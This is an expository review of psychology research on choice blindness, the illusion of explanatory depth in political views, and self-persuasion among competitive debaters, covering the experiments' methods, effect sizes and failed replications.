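The Lund group used a trick clipboard. People rated how far they agreed with a page of moral statements. When they turned the page, a slip carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the board, uncovering opposite versions. Someone who had strongly agreed that buying sex is morally reprehensible where it is legal now seemed to have strongly agreed that it is morally defensible. According to *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019), 69% of participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original answer had been at the very end of the scale.

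Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the method in the 2010 Swedish election. They asked 113 people which of the two main coalitions they intended to vote for and had them rate 12 policies that divided the coalitions, such as the tax on petrol. Meanwhile the experimenter filled in a second set of answers that leaned the other way, then secretly pasted it over the original. People corrected only 22% of the switched answers they were asked to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the side they had not meant to vote for.

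When the researchers asked people again how they would vote, their answers had moved an average of 16 points out of 100 towards the false total, compared with 2 points in a group whose answers had not been altered. One in ten people switched firmly from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from having a preference to having none. The researchers say 48% were open to switching, but that figure includes people who were undecided from the start.

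The reasons people gave for switched answers sound ordinary. In a later survey by the same group, one participant rated their agreement with bringing back a tax on the rich at 93 out of 100, but the tablet showed 15. The participant explained that people who earn more "shouldn't get punished for that", since they had often studied for years to get there.

### Coming back a week later

In most of this work the researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so nobody knew whether people would keep the position they had defended. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) therefore waited a week before telling participants. Their first experiment had 140 participants, recruited on the Lund campus, who used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 policy statements from 0 to 100 and to mark how confident they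 were. One statement proposed that the state should take over running elementary schools from local councils.

The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The tablet had moved two of these answers across the midpoint, to a random place between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. Half the participants only confirmed their answers, by reading each statement aloud and saying where their mark was and what it meant. The other half also explained why they held that view, while the experimenter avoided discussing it. Anyone who thought a mark was wrong could press a button and change it. A few minutes later, everyone rated the same statements again on paper, mixed in with new ones, and did so again about a week later.

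Participants accepted 52% of the switched answers. Minutes later, their ratings on the statements they had corrected had hardly moved, while their ratings on the statements where they had accepted the switch had moved about 22 points further towards the false answer. After an accepted switch, 73% of ratings were on the other side of the midpoint from the person's original answer, and 41% still were a week later. For corrected and untouched answers, the figure was between 10% and 12% both times.

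The second experiment, with 232 participants, gave much the same results. People accepted 50% of the switches. Of the later ratings, 67% crossed the midpoint after a few minutes and 47% after a week. The next table shows how far ratings moved towards the false answer, calculated from the researchers' pooled estimates for both experiments.

| Switched answers | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
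| Accepted, and only confirmed | 20 points | 10 points |
| Accepted, and also explained | 30 points | 20 points |
| Corrected, and only confirmed | 3 points | 2 points |
| Corrected, and also explained | 4 points | 2 points |

Explaining a false answer added about 10 points to the shift, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The added amount was as large after a week as after a few minutes, though the overall shift had shrunk.

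### Did the explaining do it?

People were randomly assigned to explain their answers or only confirm them, but whether they accepted a switch wasn't random, which complicates the comparison. Those who explained corrected about 55% of the switches, compared with about 45% for those who only confirmed. This gap appeared in both experiments, but it wasn't statistically significant in either after the researchers adjusted for factors such as confidence. Explaining may have helped some people realise that an answer was wrong. If so, the accepted answers in the explaining group were the ones people cared about least, and these might have moved further even without an explanation.

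A rough calculation gives the size of this problem. Suppose that people who only confirm their answers accept 55 of every 100 switches, and that those 55 answers move by 20 points on average. Suppose also that explaining would have led them to correct ten of the 55, and that those ten would not have moved at all. The remaining 45 would then average 55 × 20 / 45, or about 24 points. The actual average was 30, so even on this generous assumption selection accounts for less than half of the difference. Explaining probably accounts for most of the rest.

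The same two effects work against each other. Across all the switched answers, including the corrected ones, explaining increased the shift by only about 3 points, which could be chance (p = 0.23 in the first experiment and 0.085 in the second). Asking people for their reasons seems to have exposed some of the false answers and made people more attached to the others.

If giving reasons shifts people's attitudes, longer explanations might shift them more. In the second experiment, people talked for 93 seconds on average (range 36 to 255). Among those who accepted a switch, speaking time did not predict how far they later moved (p = 0.81). Among those who corrected one, people who took longer ended up slightly closer to the false answer, by about 4 points for every extra 39 seconds. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that these people had started arguing for the false answer before backtracking,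 as the experimenters had informally noticed. The link could also arise because people with less settled views took longer to press the button.

The second experiment also included three questions from the cognitive reflection test, and people with higher scores corrected more of the switches. The researchers couldn't say why. Analytical people may have had better-developed views, or they may have remembered where they put their mark. When higher scorers did miss a switch, there was no clear sign that their views shifted any less than other people's. How involved people said they were in politics was unrelated to how many switches they caught.

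### Talking oneself into a view

People moved towards whatever position they had defended, even when it was the opposite of their own. Prior beliefs and the wish to protect them cannot explain these shifts, because both favoured the original answer. This makes it more plausible that reasons can strengthen a view even when they are not why people hold it.

In the 1970s, Abraham Tesser reported that simply thinking about something tends to make a person's attitude towards it more extreme, even without new information, an effect known as mere-thought polarisation. Strandberg and colleagues cite two similar later findings. Clarkson, Tormala and Leone (2011) found that people who could think about something for up to 300 seconds became more confident and more extreme than people who had 60. Barden and Tormala (2014) found that people supported a cause more strongly the more arguments they had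 put forward for it. In those experiments people mostly thought in the direction they already leaned, but thinking also has an effect when the experimenter sets the direction by switching a person's answer.

But although about 90 seconds of giving reasons pulled people in the Lund experiments towards positions they did not hold, it did not make their real views more extreme. Participants also explained some answers that the experimenters had not altered, and on average these ended up within a fraction of a point of where they would have been without the explaining. These answers had plenty of room to move, since the average was only about halfway between the midpoint and the end of the scale. Participants may still have become surer of their real views or harder to persuade, which the agreement ratings did not measure.

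Explaining an accepted answer could change a person's view in several ways. Strandberg favours self-perception, the theory that people partly work out their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as they work out other people's. On this view, someone who sees their own mark at 20 concludes that they must disagree, and hearing themselves argue against the policy is further evidence. The researchers do not think this is irrational, since a person with a faint memory of agreeing and a clear record of disagreeing might sensibly settle somewhere in between. The average shift was about half the distance between the real answer and the false one.

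Another possible explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's beliefs and actions conflict, which people can relieve by changing the belief. Strandberg doubts it, because participants showed no sign of discomfort in hundreds of interviews. Speaking time made no difference, which suggests that taking a position aloud mattered more than how many arguments people found. Participants had also defended the answer in front of an experimenter and may have wanted to stay consistent with it. This would be a directional goal, but one aimed at defending a position they had held for only a few minutes.

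Giving reasons can also change people's views because some reasons are easier to put into words than others. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett describe experiments in which people listed reasons why their romantic relationship was going well or badly. The participants' view of the relationship shifted, and they predicted its future less accurately than people who had not given reasons. They may have based the new view on facts that were easy to report.

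### Students, voters and strong views

The participants in the 2018 experiments were mostly students in their early twenties, and the statements were about particular policies, with no party named, so one would expect their views to be weakly held. They were much less confident about the answers they did not correct than about those they did (58 against 77 out of 100 in the second experiment). In a follow-up with 118 people and more divisive topics, such as abolishing the Swedish monarchy, participants corrected 58% of the switches. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that only the extremity of the original answer predicted whether people corrected a switch. How important the issue was to them and how committed they felt did not improve the prediction.

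In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) tried the method on a more heated subject. In the weeks before the 2016 presidential election, they asked people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as being trustworthy or diplomatic, and then moved many of the answers towards the middle. The 69 people whose answers were altered corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed, and 94% went on to justify a total score that made them look open-minded. One of them had put Clinton far ahead on experience. When he was shown a nearly neutral mark as his answer, he explained that both were experienced, because Trump was a successful businessman and Clinton had spent years in office.

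Nearly all of these people were Clinton supporters, so the researchers repeated the experiment online with 498 Americans. Clinton and Trump supporters both corrected about 2.3 of the five altered answers on average, and 71% and 73%, respectively, justified their supposed open-mindedness. This suggests that neither side is much more susceptible than the other, though the sample included only 75 Trump supporters.

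People did not change their overall opinion of the candidates in either experiment. They defended a balanced view of Trump's and Clinton's traits and then favoured their own candidate as strongly as the comparison group did. People might also have resisted a less flattering label than "open-minded", such as "undecided". The researchers did not ask about the traits again, so these experiments can't show whether defending a moderate view makes anyone more moderate.

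An Argentine study raises more doubts about whether accepting false answers changes how people vote. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) adapted the Swedish election survey for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Participants interviewed face to face noticed 40% of the switched answers they were asked to justify. Most of the 56 accepted at least one false answer, but none changed their voting intention. In an online version with about 3,100 people, 5% of those with switched answers changed their vote, compared with 3.9% of those without, a difference well within chance.

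The online survey was large enough to show which answers were hardest to switch. Supporters of the governing party were most likely to notice changes to their answers about social programmes and the distribution of wealth, and opposition voters noticed changes to their answers about corruption. Each side had built its case on these issues. People who strongly agreed or disagreed with a statement also noticed changes far more often, and the researchers concluded that it was almost impossible to fool someone who felt very strongly. The Swedish moral survey suggests that this conclusion is too strong, but both studies found that people with strong views were somewhat harder to fool.

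This effect is therefore least likely in arguments about a party's central causes. It probably matters more for the many questions on which a partisan has no settled opinion. For example, someone may pick up their party's line on water pricing from a headline and then have to defend it to a colleague. They are giving reasons for a position they did not reason their way to, and they may believe it a little more afterwards. The experiments don't test this directly, because here nobody has switched the person's answer and the person knows where the position came from.

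### Misreporting a choice or changing it

Philosophers disagree about what has happened to a person who defends a switched answer. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett imagine a girl called Anna, who asks for chocolate ice cream. Her mother mishears, praises her for choosing vanilla and asks why she did. Anna replies that vanilla is the more delicate flavour. On the choice-error reading, Anna still prefers chocolate and is mistaken about what she chose. On the choice-change reading, she now prefers vanilla, and her only mistake is to think she preferred it all along.

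Whether Anna's preference has changed affects what counts as confabulation. If it has, her remark about delicate flavour may be a good reason for the preference she now has, though it still can't explain the choice she made a minute earlier. If it hasn't, she is giving reasons for a preference that doesn't exist.

Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett think that choice change is the better interpretation of at least some experiments, especially those on moral and political questions. They argue that we should believe people who sincerely report a preference unless there is good reason not to, and that an earlier, different answer is not reason enough, since people often change their minds. They also point out that people's later behaviour follows the position they defended. In the face experiments, people who were offered the same pair again tended to pick the face they had given reasons for. The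 philosopher Dominic Lopes had already interpreted the face experiments this way, suggesting that people form a new preference because of what they believe they chose.

The ratings taken a week later support this view for some of the answers. Someone whose rating is still on the other side of the midpoint, after no further contact with the experimenter, has changed their mind in any ordinary sense. But for more than half of the accepted answers, the rating was back on its original side by then. In those cases, either the change was brief or the person had misreported a view they never lost.

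Some evidence also suggests that people who miss a switch can still be influenced by their original choice. In Argentina, people who let a switched answer pass rated their confidence in it at 74 out of 100, against 80 for similar answers of their own. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people compared pairs of AI-written texts. Some who missed a switch still gave reasons that fitted the text they had originally chosen.

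*Restoring sight in choice blindness* measured participants' pupil size and found that they sometimes noticed a switch but didn't mention it during the experiment. Other participants were close to indifferent and apparently changed their minds when they saw the new outcome. If some of the Lund students also noticed and went along with the false answer, they knew they were arguing for a side that was not theirs. The effect of explaining would then come less from false beliefs about oneself and more from making the argument.

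## Explaining how a policy works instead of saying why one supports it

People in the Lund experiments had little trouble finding reasons for answers they had never given. They would probably have found it harder to explain, step by step, how a policy works. Someone explaining a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would have to say who initially gets the permits, why a power company would sell some of its permits, and how that affects the price of electricity. Many supporters would get stuck explaining why a company would sell.

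In 2013 a group of American researchers reported that people's political views become more moderate when they get stuck trying to explain how a policy works. Later, larger experiments have mostly confirmed that getting stuck makes people less confident that they understand the policy, but they have not found that it moderates their views.

### Knowing what a thing is for

The idea came from research on everyday objects. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure of Rozenblit and Keil (2002), who asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rated their understanding again, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was larger for mechanisms than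 for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

*The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues* (Yılmaz, 2021) reviews several possible causes of this illusion. People can see the parts of a bicycle whenever they look at one, and may mistake this for remembering the details. They also rarely have to explain anything in full, so they seldom find out what they don't know. In Lawson (2006), almost half the participants could not correctly fill in the missing parts of a drawing of a bicycle, and expert cyclists did no better than anyone else.

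People may also confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone connecting a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, and an answer about radio waves would not help. Likewise, a voter may know that a flat tax charges everyone the same rate and think they therefore understand what it would do to the economy.

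### Six policies and two kinds of question

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, applied this to politics. They asked 198 Americans, recruited online, about six policies: sanctions on Iran, a higher retirement age, a single-payer health system, cap and trade, a national flat tax, and merit pay for teachers. Participants rated how well they understood each one, from 1 to 7. They then explained two of the policies, and after each explanation rated their understanding of that policy again.

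Average claimed understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45. The researchers also scored how extreme people's positions were, from 0 to 3, by counting the steps between their answer and the middle of a seven-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly in favor". Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28, roughly as if one person in eight had moved one step towards the middle.

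Someone who has just written a poor explanation may feel obliged to tone down their earlier answer. The other 111 participants therefore gave their positions only after explaining. Their average was 1.19, also lower than the first group's average of 1.41 before explaining (p = 0.048).

In the second experiment, 47 people explained how two policies worked and 65 listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. These were the 112 of 141 recruits who passed an attention check. The explainers again became less sure of their understanding and more moderate. Those who listed reasons rated their understanding slightly lower than before, mainly because some could not think of any reason, and their positions did not change on average. People whose reason was simply a judgment of the policy became more extreme.

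In the third experiment, 92 people either explained how a policy works or listed reasons for their view of it. They then chose whether to keep a 20-cent bonus, turn it down, or give it to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people who had started with the strongest views, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained the policy.

### From ignorance to moderation

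Fernbach and colleagues proposed that people often hold extreme positions because they think they understand how a policy works. Trying to explain it makes them notice that they don't, so they become less certain and more moderate. Listing reasons does not have this effect, because reasons can draw on values, hearsay and general principles, none of which require much knowledge of the policy.

The data fitted this account. People whose claimed understanding fell further took less extreme positions afterwards (r = −0.19), and people who were less certain of their positions were much less extreme (r = −0.75). But the researchers measured certainty only once, after the explanation, so the second correlation would also appear if people with extreme views were already more certain. The second correlation also suggests that some people use the middle of the scale to mean "not sure", so someone who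 moves from 6 to 5 may like the policy as much as before but have less confidence in their opinion.

The evidence that explaining a policy changes positions more than listing reasons was weak. Fernbach and colleagues report a significant difference (p < 0.05), but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.051. The final sample also had more people who listed reasons than people who explained, perhaps because those who found explaining tedious or difficult were more likely to fail the attention check at the end. If so, the two groups were no longer quite comparable. The imbalance could also have arisen when the researchers assigned people to groups.

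A later experiment shows that this is a real risk. In *I know that I know nothing* (Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo, 2018), which used the same two tasks, 41% of people asked to explain gave up before the end, compared with 25% of those asked for reasons.

The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes the journal, presented the 2013 finding as a way to open up heated debates. Its announcement, *Extreme Political Attitudes May Stem From an Illusion of Understanding*, quotes Fernbach calling it "a rare case" in which asking people to explain makes them back off extreme positions.

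### Larger samples, no moderation

Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, ran two close replications of the second experiment, with 306 and 405 people, and close and conceptual replications of the third, with 343 people. They preregistered all of these.

As in 2013, participants said they understood policies less well after explaining them. But their positions did not become more moderate, and they favoured their own side as much as before. None of the key effects was statistically significant, and only one passed Crawford and Ruscio's "small telescopes" analysis, which tests whether the original study could plausibly have detected an effect as small as the replication's. Justifying a belief did strengthen it, as earlier research had reported. The Lund students, however, did not become more extreme when they explained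 their real views.

The replications of the second experiment deserve much more weight than the original analysis. They had 711 participants in total, more than six times as many. The original estimates were also close to the threshold for significance, and small studies are most likely to cross that threshold when they happen to overestimate an effect.

Other attempts have gone no better:

| Test | Participants | Claimed understanding | Positions |
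|---|---|---|---|
| Fernbach and colleagues, second experiment | 112 | Fell more after explaining than after listing reasons | More moderate after explaining |
| Crawford and Ruscio, two replications of it | 306 and 405 | Fell after explaining | No moderation |
| Yılmaz, two replications of it | 241 and 250 | No larger fall after explaining than after listing reasons | No more moderation than after listing reasons |
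| Walker and colleagues | 5,139 | Not the main result | More extreme |

Yılmaz, in a master's thesis at Boğaziçi University, suspected that explaining a policy might moderate people's views only on issues they don't see as moral, since someone who opposes a policy on principle doesn't need to know how it works. Each replication therefore included two moral and two non-moral policies. Explaining the non-moral policies did not moderate views any more than listing reasons did, and it did not lower people's claimed understanding any more either.

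The largest test comes from Hong Kong, after the city's recent political conflict. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports three replications and extensions on more controversial issues than the original ones. People took more extreme positions after setting out their understanding of a policy. Perhaps people who are asked to explain a policy on a subject that has divided their city argue for or against it instead. The Hong Kong studies differed from the 2013 ones in several ways, so they are better evidence that the original effect does not generalise than that explaining a policy usually makes people more extreme.

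Asking people to explain how a policy works can lower their confidence that they understand it, but researchers have not shown that doing so moderates their political positions.

### What the fall in confidence means

Even the fall in claimed understanding may not come from people discovering gaps in their knowledge of the policy. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people rated their understanding of six things, explained one, and then rated all six again. In two of the three experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far ratings fell on the seven-point scale.

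| Experiment | The item they explained | Items they did not explain | All items, after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| Devices (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Devices, nature and economics (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who had tried to explain how a zipper works also claimed to know less about how a helicopter flies or how snow forms. An unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson, which Meyers and colleagues discuss, found the same with policies. Explaining a flat tax lowered people's claimed understanding of merit pay for teachers. So a failed explanation seems to make people feel less knowledgeable in general, which is less specific than learning that they don't know how cap and trade works.

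The last column shows that ratings fall somewhat even when people explain nothing, perhaps because they think again or because first ratings tend to run high. Fernbach and colleagues' first experiment had no such comparison, so part of its fall of 0.37 probably had nothing to do with explaining. But explaining must also lower ratings, because the explainers' ratings fell further than the copyists'. In Voelkel and colleagues' main study, with 492 people, claimed understanding fell by 0.24 among explainers and did not change significantly among those who listed reasons. Those participants had chosen the three policies that mattered most to them, so the effect extends to policies people care about.

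Some of the fall seems to depend on the particular explanation. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, used ChatGPT to score the quality of people's explanations. The further an explanation fell short of the understanding its writer had claimed, the more the writer's rating of their own understanding dropped, but only for the items they had explained. People may therefore lose a little confidence in everything, and more in what they explained badly.

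### Less sure, and no easier to persuade

A person who feels less knowledgeable might be more open to other people, even if their position stays the same. Voelkel and colleagues tested whether explaining how a policy works would reduce people's dislike of groups with different political views. In a first study of 296 people, it did not do so overall, but it seemed to among political moderates. They then ran the main study to check the result for moderates, and it did not replicate.

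In *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Humiston (2023) first confirmed, with a much larger sample than earlier studies had used, that people say they understand a policy less well after explaining it. Some participants then explained a policy before reading a persuasive argument about it. The argument persuaded them less than it persuaded other participants, the opposite of what Humiston had expected.

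Earlier work by Meyers and colleagues suggests otherwise. After failing to explain something, even something unrelated such as how a helicopter takes off, people revised their opinions on economic questions more when they learned what professional economists thought than when they learned what the public thought. The two results may be compatible. Someone who has just felt ignorant has a good reason to defer to experts, but may also distrust their own ability to judge an argument, and so keep their opinion after hearing one.

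Being unable to explain a policy may not be a good reason to become more moderate about it, because many people never based their support on knowing how it works. They may trust a party or an expert who favours it, or think it fair whatever its effects. Steven Sloman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, argues in *The Cost of Conviction* (2026) that people often see an issue in terms of sacred values instead of consequences, and that this makes them less willing to compromise. If so, asking people how a policy works might help only when they already care mainly about results. Yılmaz's experiments count somewhat against this, because explaining did no better on the non-moral policies. But even when a policy isn't a moral issue for most people, they may not judge it by its results.

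A failed explanation also makes people doubt what they thought they knew, but it gives them nothing to replace it. Unlike an instruction to consider the opposite, it doesn't direct them to the other side's evidence. *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization* (2025) reports more success with teaching people facts about policies. Participants were willing to learn facts that went against their initial attitudes as well as facts that supported them. As they learned more, their attitudes became more moderate, and the change was still visible a month later. Facts on both sides can give people a reason to move towards the middle that a failed explanation doesn't provide.

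## Arguing an assigned side in a debate

Competitive debaters also learn facts on both sides of a question, but they hear the other side's facts from their opponents. Tournament organisers assign the sides, so debaters often defend positions they don't hold. Unlike the Lund participants, they know that someone else chose their position.

Psychologists showed in the 1950s that defending a position can change a person's own view. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) begins with two studies by Janis and King (1954, 1956). When people had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with, their private opinions moved towards it, and further than those of people who only heard the speech. Festinger and Carlsmith then paid students to tell another person that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 afterwards rated the task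 1.8 points higher than students who hadn't said this, but students paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. Festinger and Carlsmith attributed the difference to cognitive dissonance. The $20 was an obvious reason to say something untrue, but students paid only $1 could relieve their discomfort by deciding that the task wasn't so bad.

Debaters have at least as good an excuse for arguing something they don't believe as people who were paid $20 to do it, because everyone in the room knows that the organisers drew the sides at random. If dissonance were the only reason people come to believe what they argue, debaters' opinions should hardly move.

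### Four tournaments and three measures

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested this at four international tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions, such as whether to regret the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. In each debate, two pairs spoke for the motion and two against. After learning the motion, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without researching it, then debated for about an hour.

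Random assignment separates the effect of arguing a side from what debaters already believed. Debaters also know that the assignment is random, whereas people told to argue for one side in a laboratory may suspect that the experimenter chose it because it is right.

The researchers measured three things, the first of which was belief in relevant facts. For the motion on freedom of movement, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. This statement, if true, would help the side that regretted freedom of movement. Debaters' chance of winning a cash prize was 1 − (R − r)², where r is the probability they gave and R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Someone who thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true has a 79% chance of winning if they say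 70%, but only a 75% chance if they exaggerate and say 90%.

The second measure was confidence in the case itself, which debaters gave as the probability that their side would win most of the other debates held on the same motion at the same time. Excluding their own debate kept their opinion of their own skill from affecting the estimate. Finally, debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion, choosing from nine splits.

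Debaters answered factual questions at the start of the tournament, before they knew any motions. They completed all three measures after preparing and before the first speech, then repeated most of these measures after the debate, before the judges announced the result. The researchers varied the factual questions so that nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

### An hour of opposing arguments

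At the start of the tournament, the two sides held the same factual beliefs. After fifteen minutes of preparation, each side found the facts that favoured its position more believable, and the gap between them was 7.2 percentage points. The gap in confidence was 5.9 points, and the difference in donations was too small to distinguish from zero. The table shows the results after the debate. The confidence figures come from the online tournaments because the researchers did not repeat that question at the others.

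| Gap between the two sides | After preparing | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations (in steps between splits) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The factual gap after the debate was plausibly between about 2.5 and 7.5 points, so the debate may have narrowed it but did not remove it. At the online tournaments, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day, and about 80% of the gap remained.

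These shifts are modest. A seven-point gap means that a typical debater moved about three or four points, and the average effect across the three measures was about a fifth of the size found in laboratory studies. People who accepted switched answers in the Lund experiments moved much further, but they thought they were defending their own view.

Debaters at the online tournaments listened to one another. The number of arguments they could name for the opposing side rose from 2.8 before the debate to 3.5 after it, and the share of their arguments that favoured their own side fell from 57% to 54.5%. Their remaining disagreement is therefore harder to defend. Thomas Kelly's point that people may reasonably differ if they have found different considerations fits the survey taken after preparation, when debaters could name almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. It fits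 less well after the debate, when both sides had spent an hour hearing much the same speeches.

Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that the one-sided search for arguments accounts for 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. Finding good arguments for a motion would plausibly make someone think it likely to win, but it is less clear why it would change their estimate of a survey result, unless they infer that a claim is true because it fits the case they have just built.

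Debaters with more than the median number of years in debating showed a gap of about 4 points on facts, compared with 10 among the rest, but the two groups were equally biased in their confidence. The judges, who were experienced debaters themselves, predicted the gaps fairly well. At the online tournaments, they expected gaps of 10.5 points on facts and 7.7 on confidence, and the actual gaps were 7.8 and 7.2. Debaters therefore seem to show a bias that people in their own community know about.

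A prize of €50 instead of €5 made no clear difference either, although payment shrinks partisan gaps in surveys. Judges who answered the same questions had a 69% chance of winning the prize and debaters about 65%, so even with €50 at stake, the debaters' bias cost them only about €2 on average, which may have been too little to make them think differently.

The debates may have reduced disagreement along political lines. After preparing, debaters whose politics matched the motion rated facts supporting it 4.6 points more believable than other debaters did, whichever side they had to argue. After the debate, the difference was 1.4 points. The estimates are imprecise, so the fall could be due to chance, but donations followed the same pattern. Many debaters were arguing against their own politics, so the debate gave them no reason to defend those politics.

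### Reasoning to justify and reasoning to find out

A debater preparing a speech has a directional goal, set by the organisers, and needs to know about opposing arguments mainly to answer them. Someone with an accuracy goal, who wants to find out whether the motion is right, would spend as long on the other side's best argument as on their own.

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing. People depend on what others tell them, but others may be mistaken or dishonest, so listeners need to be careful. A speaker whom the listener doesn't fully trust can start from something the listener already believes and show that the conclusion follows, which lets the listener check the argument directly. According to this argumentative theory of reasoning, the ability to produce and judge reasons spread because it let people share more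 information, more reliably.

If the theory is right, people producing arguments should look mainly for ones that support their own side. Mercier and Sperber cite an experiment by Koriat and colleagues (1980) in which people answered general knowledge questions. Those who then had to give reasons for their answers were as overconfident as those who gave no reasons, which suggests that people look for supporting reasons without being asked. Those who had to give reasons against their answers were much less overconfident.

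People should also judge other people's arguments more fairly than they produce their own, provided they want to know the answer. A group that disagrees can then do better than its members would alone, because each person argues for one answer and the others find its faults. Mercier and Sperber's best example is a puzzle with four cards that show E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but as many as 80% have solved it in groups. Transcripts show that most people gave up their first answer only when someone convinced them it was wrong.

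People can also solve such puzzles alone if they want the rule to be false. When the rule was an unflattering stereotype of participants' own group, more than half of them tested it correctly, compared with fewer than 20% of other participants. But when everyone in a group already agrees, nobody has a reason to look for faults in the shared opinion, and discussion tends to strengthen it.

The tournaments fit this account reasonably well. Mercier and Sperber expect groups to correct their members when people disagree but share an interest in the truth, and debaters share an interest only in a good debate. However, almost any result could be made to fit. If debaters had converged, we could have said they were correcting one another, and when they don't, we can say they weren't seeking the truth. A proper test would have to vary people's goals, for example by having some pairs argue to win and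 others argue to agree on an answer.

Political arguments are also very different from card puzzles. Anyone can check the puzzle's answer once they have seen the reasoning, but arguments about immigration or taxes rarely end with one side seeing its mistake. Mercier and Sperber suggest that good arguments should still tend to win on such questions, though the truth will not always win.

### Objections to the argumentative theory

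Some critics object to the theory's evolutionary account. The linguist Jean-Louis Dessalles, in a commentary printed with Mercier and Sperber's article, asks what speakers gain by improving everyone else's knowledge, since natural selection favours traits that benefit the individuals who have them. Dessalles thinks people argue to show off their ability to spot lies and errors. *The enduring enigma of reason*, a later response to the theory, also questions whether favouring one's own side is an adaptation, and whether reason must have evolved to benefit individuals rather than groups.

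Another commentator, Wim De Neys, points out that people try to be logical even when they have nobody to persuade. They take longer over a puzzle when its intuitive answer conflicts with the logical one, even if they then get it wrong. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument but holds that people came to use it for reflection and for making decisions. If Evans is right, people do not have to reason like lawyers, and their goals and circumstances will affect whether they do.

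People also give reasons to show whose side they are on, and Mercier and Sperber (2019) accept that this can be a person's main goal. They argue that reasoning probably did not evolve for this purpose, because a plain statement of opinion or a political badge shows allegiance just as well. They also concede that other theories make most of the same predictions. Their evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that people search for reasons one-sidedly than for their explanation of why people do so.

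### Taking a position before or after thinking

The same person can reason either way, depending on when they commit to a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify them to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half wrote down their thoughts on each issue before stating their position, and half did so afterwards.

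The researchers rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty was barbaric scored 1, while someone who saw it as fitting for terrible crimes but worried about executing the innocent scored 3.

| Whom they expected to answer to | Thoughts before stating a position | Thoughts after stating a position |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
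| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought most even-handedly when they had not yet taken a position and did not know their listener's views. If they knew those views, they tended to move their own position towards them. Once they had stated a position, expecting to justify it made their thoughts simpler and more one-sided. Stating a position anonymously did not have this effect, so people became defensive only when they had both stated a position and expected to justify it to someone.

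The differences are small for a seven-point scale, and complex answers aren't always more accurate. Someone who lists the other side's points may only be preparing to rebut them. But the experiment helps explain what happened at the tournaments, where debaters had a side and an audience before they began to think.

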